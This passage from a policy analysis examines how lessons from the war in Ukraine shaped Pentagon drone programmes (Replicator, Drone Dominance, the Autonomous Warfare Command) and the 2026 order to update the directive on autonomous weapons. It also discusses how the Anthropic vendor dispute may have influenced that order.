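The war in Ukraine offers less guidance on distance. Eric Heginbotham, an MIT specialist in Asian security, told The Cipher Brief that truly cheap drones would have to be small and short-ranged, so troops would need to launch them from or near Taiwan. Extending their range would make them bigger, he said, and the Pentagon would then be tempted to add missions and cost. Shaan Shaikh of CSIS replied in effect that cheap drones can have a long range. Iran's Shahed-136 is slow and loud, but it can reportedly fly 1,500 kilometres.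 Kumar said the Pentagon had begun work on a low-cost drone by reverse-engineering a Shahed. Longer range alone would not solve the problems of rough seas and layered Chinese defenses, which Jim Mitre of RAND raised in the same discussion.

General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, objected more broadly to copying Ukraine. He said at Brookings that Ukraine has one war it must survive, and that this is only a "subset" of what American forces have to prepare for.

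### Numbers or adaptability

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought the Pentagon risked drawing the wrong lesson. In *Outside Perspectives on the DoD's Replicator Program*, his written testimony for a House hearing in October 2023, he argued that adding mass would probably not help the United States deter or defeat China. In his view, China is close to the likely battlefield and can concentrate on American forces, so it can field targets more cheaply than the United States can hit them. He wrote that a contest of numbers would leave the Pentagon "perpetually playing catch-up."

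He thinks Ukraine wanted drones more for adaptability than for mass. Drones gave it ways to attack and to coordinate its fire that Russia often failed to anticipate or counter. The United States could lose that advantage by using drones as extensions of crewed ships and aircraft, because China has studied how those ships and aircraft operate and built weapons to exploit their weaknesses.

Clark compared the choice to automating a warehouse. A company can try to build a robot that does everything a worker does, an approach that has mostly failed, or it can buy simple robotic carts and reorganize the work around them, leaving people to recognize and pick up awkward objects. He wanted Replicator to take the second approach, starting from a commander's problem and combining existing drones to solve it. An Air Force drone meant to slip past defenses and drop bombs, for example, could be ready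 sooner if it only had to jam enemy radars.

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, put more emphasis on numbers at the same hearing. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, cited a May 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month but could replace them because they were cheap and commercially available. He also pointed to Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone, which cost so little, about $100,000, that Ukrainian defenders often chose to save their scarce missiles rather than shoot it down. The loss figure fits poorly with Hicks and Sherman's claim that drone production in Ukraine and Russia had "just begun to scale" that summer. Replicator's goal of several thousand drones over two years was smaller than Ukraine's estimated losses in a single month.

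Scharre expected trouble with cost, speed and scale. The Pentagon tends to add requirements and make each system harder to destroy, which raises the price until the systems are too expensive to lose. Major weapons take an average of 11 years from the start of a programme to first use. DIU had moved much faster, but usually with small, one-off projects. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the secretary of defense had to step in personally to get urgently needed equipment such as mine-resistant vehicles, and Scharre thought Replicator would need similar attention.

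Ukraine's experience supports both men up to a point. An army that loses thousands of drones a month needs a large supply, but drones of a single design are of little use once the enemy learns to jam them. Accounts from the people who ran the programme seem to strengthen Clark's point. Kumar admitted at Brookings that she had first thought mostly about getting more hardware, but that software turned out to be the main difficulty. Allen's team spent about six months gathering the Pentagon's scattered test data in a few places where developers could use it. Berger, too, saw "the speed of adaptation" as the main lesson of Ukraine.

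### Replicator and the directive

A programme to field thousands of autonomous systems seemed bound to test Directive 3000.09. Zachary Kallenborn told The Cipher Brief that drones with autonomous targeting would need the directive's additional review, which would delay the programme. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported for the Associated Press that the programme was expected to force hard choices about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment.

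Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. That is correct under the directive's definitions. A reconnaissance drone that flies itself is not a weapon, and a loitering munition that attacks only what its operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could therefore have met its entire goal for Replicator without any senior reviews. Hicks also said there was "always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," in remarks reported in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023). A person can be responsible for the use of force without approving each target, so her assurance did not rule out autonomous weapons.

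It is not publicly known whether any Replicator weapon went through the review. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed one, but in the summer of 2023 Horowitz told DefenseScoop that "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems." A spokesperson repeated the line in September without giving a reason. A senior official working on autonomy said slightly more that August: the Pentagon had "started that process" under the new directive, but the details were classified. Secrecy about Replicator may partly explain the silence, since announcing that a drone had passed the review would tell China that the drone could choose its own targets.

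The silence makes it impossible to tell whether the directive slowed Replicator. At Brookings, Kumar said organizational and human problems, including working through the autonomy directive, were likely to hold back future autonomous systems longer than technical ones.

### Hundreds delivered, thousands promised

Less than a year into the programme, Hicks said it was "on track" to field multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025, according to Breaking Defense. She repeated this ten days before leaving office in January 2025. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems." None of these statements included the number of drones that troops had received.

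The lower count comes from Allen, who said at Brookings that by the time he left, in June 2025, the programme had delivered "hundreds of drones" to the forces and put thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of mission accomplished." That is fair if signed contracts count, but Hicks had promised to field the systems, and the drones on contract had not yet been delivered.

Deliveries had begun in May 2024, and about 13 months later the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems. To field even 2,000 by the deadline, it would have had to deliver more than 1,000 in the remaining two or three months. Production was speeding up, so it may have done so, but the programme probably missed its target. Clark had warned in 2023 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of useful systems in two years.

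The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that delays were one reason the Pentagon had moved the work to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that they cannot say whether Replicator met its goal on time or, if not, why. They suggest that it may have met the goal since, and mention that high winds and wildfires in California disrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

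Allen judged the programme partly by what it changed for individual units. In May 2025 an Army brigade commander visited the Replicator office. His brigade had no modern drones a year earlier, but after exercises the commander counted its Switchblades and reconnaissance drones among his most lethal equipment. His staff spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing. Allen thought the Army probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered on land.

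## New commands and an ordered rewrite, 2025 to 2026

Replicator's systems were expensive. The Pentagon's next programme was meant to buy cheap FPV drones like those used in Ukraine. President Trump signed an executive order on "drone dominance" in June 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it with a memorandum in July. That year Congress set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, including just over $1 billion for FPV drones weighing less than 20 pounds.

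### Drone Dominance

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 5 March 2026, officials described the resulting programme, Drone Dominance (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Travis Metz, the programme manager, had just spent two weeks at Fort Benning, Georgia, where about 100 service members tested drones from 25 companies. They got two hours of training on each drone, flew missions such as hitting a target 10 kilometres away, and judged whether they would take that drone to war.

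The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 one-way attack drones from the winners at $5,000 each. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests. The goal was to buy 300,000 drones by 2027, with the price falling below $2,000 each by the end of the programme. The programme's $1.1 billion would cover 300,000 drones at an average of about $3,700 each, so the price would have to fall from $5,000 for the plan to work, but not all the way to $2,000.

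Ukraine set the standard for both price and quantity. Metz told senators that Ukraine built about 4.5 million drones in 2025, nearly all of them in this size range, and that its FPV drones cost from about $500 to the low thousands. He expected it to build about 6 million in 2026. At that rate, Ukraine would take less than a month to build as many drones as the programme's entire target.

Officials cited the war more openly than Hicks had for Replicator. Owen West, the programme's senior adviser, began with the "staggering proportion of the casualties" that cheap drones cause in Ukraine, although he also mentioned Iran, Israel, Colombia, Thailand and Cambodia. Metz said the world's best drones were Ukrainian. He had invited Ukrainian companies to compete and expected them to eventually move their core manufacturing to the United States. Two were accepted into the first round.

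Some senators doubted that the Pentagon was learning enough from the war. Jeanne Shaheen said American officers in Eastern Europe had told her that nobody was in Ukraine taking advantage of the new technology, and that Ukraine had become "a bad word in the Pentagon." She contrasted the programme's six-month rounds with Ukrainian drones that changed every two weeks. Metz replied that software could change much faster than the drones themselves, with some AI models retrained nightly or weekly. Richard Blumenthal asked whether West and Metz had been to Ukraine. West had not been since 2018, and Metz had never gone, though many of his staff had.

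China figured in the programme mainly as a supplier to avoid. Chinese companies hold more than 90 percent of the world market for small non-military drones, and the programme's first goal was to build an American supply chain. From the second round it would ban Chinese batteries and motors. The drones themselves are poorly suited to a war with China. Metz conceded that the distances in the Pacific ruled them out for many missions there, and he expected troops to use most of them in training. Ukraine's influence is therefore easier to see in this purchase than in Replicator.

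Jamming also shaped the tests. Companies coped with poor radio conditions in the Georgia forest by using methods such as fibre-optic cables or software that recognized the target over the last 100 metres. For the second round, planned for August 2026, Metz said a Pentagon counter-drone task force would block satellite navigation and communications and try to bring down every drone. He wanted drones that did not need constant piloting.

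Senator Jack Reed worried that large numbers of autonomous systems would make miscalculation more likely. Metz assured him that operators were "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time." A person in the loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. Just Security says the second arrangement most closely matches the directive's supervised autonomous weapons, which need senior review when used to attack. Metz may have been speaking loosely, because drones with only terminal guidance are semi-autonomous. But his assurance is hard to reconcile with the reason for buying the software, since an operator cannot supervise a drone after jamming has cut the link.

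### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

DAWG, Replicator's successor, focuses on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. According to CSIS, it started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Congress may not grant the full request, but even a small part of it would exceed the roughly $1 billion cost of Replicator's first round.

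At the March hearing, DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, said autonomous systems were already "a reality on the battlefield" in Ukraine and the Middle East. He took his main lesson from Rubicon, a Russian drone unit with its own command structure that hunts high-value targets. Marks argued that the decisive advantage comes from organizing to use the technology well. The example supports a separate organization for drones, but it does not show that Rubicon inspired DAWG, which had inherited earlier work and already existed when Marks made the comparison.

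Days before the hearing, American forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, in the war with Iran. The drone, LUCAS, was reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed-136. Russia has also used drones of this type heavily. CSIS counts about 5,300 of them in Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 missiles. Marks said the Pentagon needed attack drones for the Pacific that could fly "a lot further" than those it was designing.

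GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* reports that Hegseth cited lessons from the war in Ukraine when he said autonomy was already reshaping warfare. He favoured a mix of autonomous systems and service members equipped with AI, rather than simply replacing troops with machines.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 29 April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, meaning one placed under an existing command. He reorganized procurement first. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

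Hegseth's plan had grown by 30 September, when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be a full combatant command under a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt," not that one type of drone wins wars. He wanted to link procurement with operations so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs could learn from each other quickly.

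This is close to Bryan Clark's 2023 argument for adaptability over mass. It also ties the new command to the war more explicitly than the 2023 announcements tied the revised directive to it. But Hegseth had other reasons for the command. A summary of the department's release, *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), presents it as building on Drone Dominance. The department said Drone Dominance had sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The military was also struggling to buy affordable drones in quantity.

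*Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the command's job as advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services. Each service will set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Hegseth also announced new military job specialties so that troops could make a career in autonomous warfare.

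He gave the planning to a team called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. West runs it with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Their one-page memo of 30 November, described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, set these dates:

| Deadline | Task |
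|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and "service-like authorities" |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The passages Vincent quotes, which do not mention Ukraine, describe the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange," which means spending less on an attack or a defense than the enemy does. Michael Horowitz had made the same argument about expensive American missiles and cheap Houthi drones.

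A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Delegation might be enough to start work, but he can delegate only powers he already has. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expected all of Hegseth's latest initiatives to face a long process, with bipartisan support for some and opposition to others.

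### The order to update the directive

The White House issued NSPM-11, its memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, after Hegseth had promised a command but before he announced one. The memorandum gave him 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems." The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy and ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and chooses systems that "respect the chain of command."

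As of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no known public text or news report of an updated directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publicizing it. The Department of Defense text of January 2023 is still the latest known version.

The annual review would itself be a large change. Under the old ten-year rule, a policy could fall far behind the weapons it governed. Yearly reviews would let officials respond sooner to drones like the V2U, but could also leave programme managers unsure which rules will apply when a weapon that takes years to develop is ready to field.

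The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive to change, and its general policy could support looser or tighter rules. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," which could mean fewer or faster senior reviews. But it also requires rigorous testing and "controllable" AI systems, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Operators cannot correct a jammed drone on its way to a target, so applying that definition to every moment of flight would rule out the onboard guidance that armies in Ukraine have adopted. Officials would more likely treat the limits set before launch and the changes made after each mission as sufficient control.

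### What the update should do

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software. They note that the directive already defines such a weapon by its ability to select and engage targets, but that people still picture a drone or a missile. Software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once may soon make the choice of target instead. They argue that if this software can select and engage targets without further human intervention, it should also count as an autonomous weapon system.

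Their main evidence is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew to include live video with AI analysis and tools that keep friendly drones out of each other's way. Ukraine has around 400 types of drones, which it could not manage without a common system. Russia has been building its own equivalents, but in the United States each service is developing a separate network.

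Delta is good evidence that armies with many drones need common software, but weaker evidence for a new definition. Bondar and Mande say that a commander still decides whether to attack in a Ukrainian strike, and they expect software to make such decisions only "eventually." Their formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets on its own. It would close a real gap, but it would leave out Delta as they describe it. Elsewhere they would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction," which could take in a great deal of intelligence and planning software and overwhelm the senior reviewers.

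Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers to refine the existing definitions. He wants the Pentagon to say how narrow a "specific target group" must be and to explain how its terms apply to current weapons and to AI agents that propose plans to commanders. He takes hard cases from Ukraine, particularly the V2U and Operation Spiderweb, and also from Libya and Iran. In Libya, analysts and the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 disagreed over whether forces had used the drone autonomously.

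Tan's most useful example for American policy is the Altius, a drone that the Pentagon bought through Replicator. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator had to make the final decision to attack. The same drone could therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how the military intends to use it. Intended use is already a factor under the directive, so clearer examples may help more than a new definition.

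Before the memorandum, Horowitz had argued that the directive's requirements did not impose an undue burden. On that view, the update would need to clear up misunderstandings about the requirements more than lower them.

In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He feared that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, so that an ally would stop letting American forces use its bases or airspace. He asked six sets of questions, including whether DAWG had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June.

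The war in Ukraine offers some support for Gallego's concern, though he did not mention it. Russian crews have apparently painted stripes on trucks to hide them from drones. Making a drone attack the wrong side is harder, but both depend on finding weaknesses that testing missed. The memorandum's schedule also supports him. It allowed 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI for review, but the new weapons rule was due a month earlier. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether safeguards have weakened, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

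Senator Mark Kelly wanted Congress to write its own rules. At the March hearing, three months before the memorandum, he said correctly that "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not necessarily mean a person is involved when a weapon selects or attacks a target. He said Congress had set no clear framework for AI in lethal operations and needed to decide whether a person must make the final decision. Kelly had met ten wounded soldiers at a Ukrainian military hospital, nine of them hit by FPVs, but LUCAS and the fighting in Iran prompted his questions about autonomy. Marks declined to discuss LUCAS in public and answered the general question by saying that every weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict, but Kelly was not sure that the law had dealt with the issue.

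### The dispute with Anthropic

The order to rewrite the directive may have stemmed more from a dispute with a supplier than from events on any battlefield. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out over issues including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The White House memorandum followed four months later. It accused earlier administrations of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or materially modify one without the government's approval. It also directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

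The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but these provisions fit the dispute well. They also affect the directive, because its update must be consistent with the policy that contains the rule on vendors. The demand for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" could be another response to the dispute or ordinary language about accountability. Bondar and Mande of CSIS had a similar worry about suppliers. They wanted the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions."

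The dispute explains the contract rules better than it explains the rewrite, because the White House could have dealt with suppliers without changing a directive on weapons. But the dispute did bring the directive's definitions into public debate, which may help explain why the memorandum singled out the directive.

The memorandum's text reflects a general push to adopt AI more than the war in Ukraine, which it never mentions. Adoption is the first of its four policy goals, and the order to update the directive appears among instructions on computing, hiring and purchasing that also apply to the intelligence agencies. The stated reason for annual reviews is the pace of change in AI. The passage closest to the war describes America's competitors as having deployed "sophisticated autonomous technologies" with little regard for human oversight. That could describe the V2U, but it could also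 refer to China.

The order would probably have mentioned jamming or cheap drones, which took up much of the March hearing, if the war in Ukraine had been its main cause. The public text may not give every reason, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex. Still, the available evidence suggests that AI adoption was the main cause of the rewrite and that the Anthropic dispute probably added urgency. The updated directive would be better evidence. New rules for drones that lose the link to their operators would suggest that the war influenced the drafters, while new conditions on commercial AI models would suggest that the dispute did.
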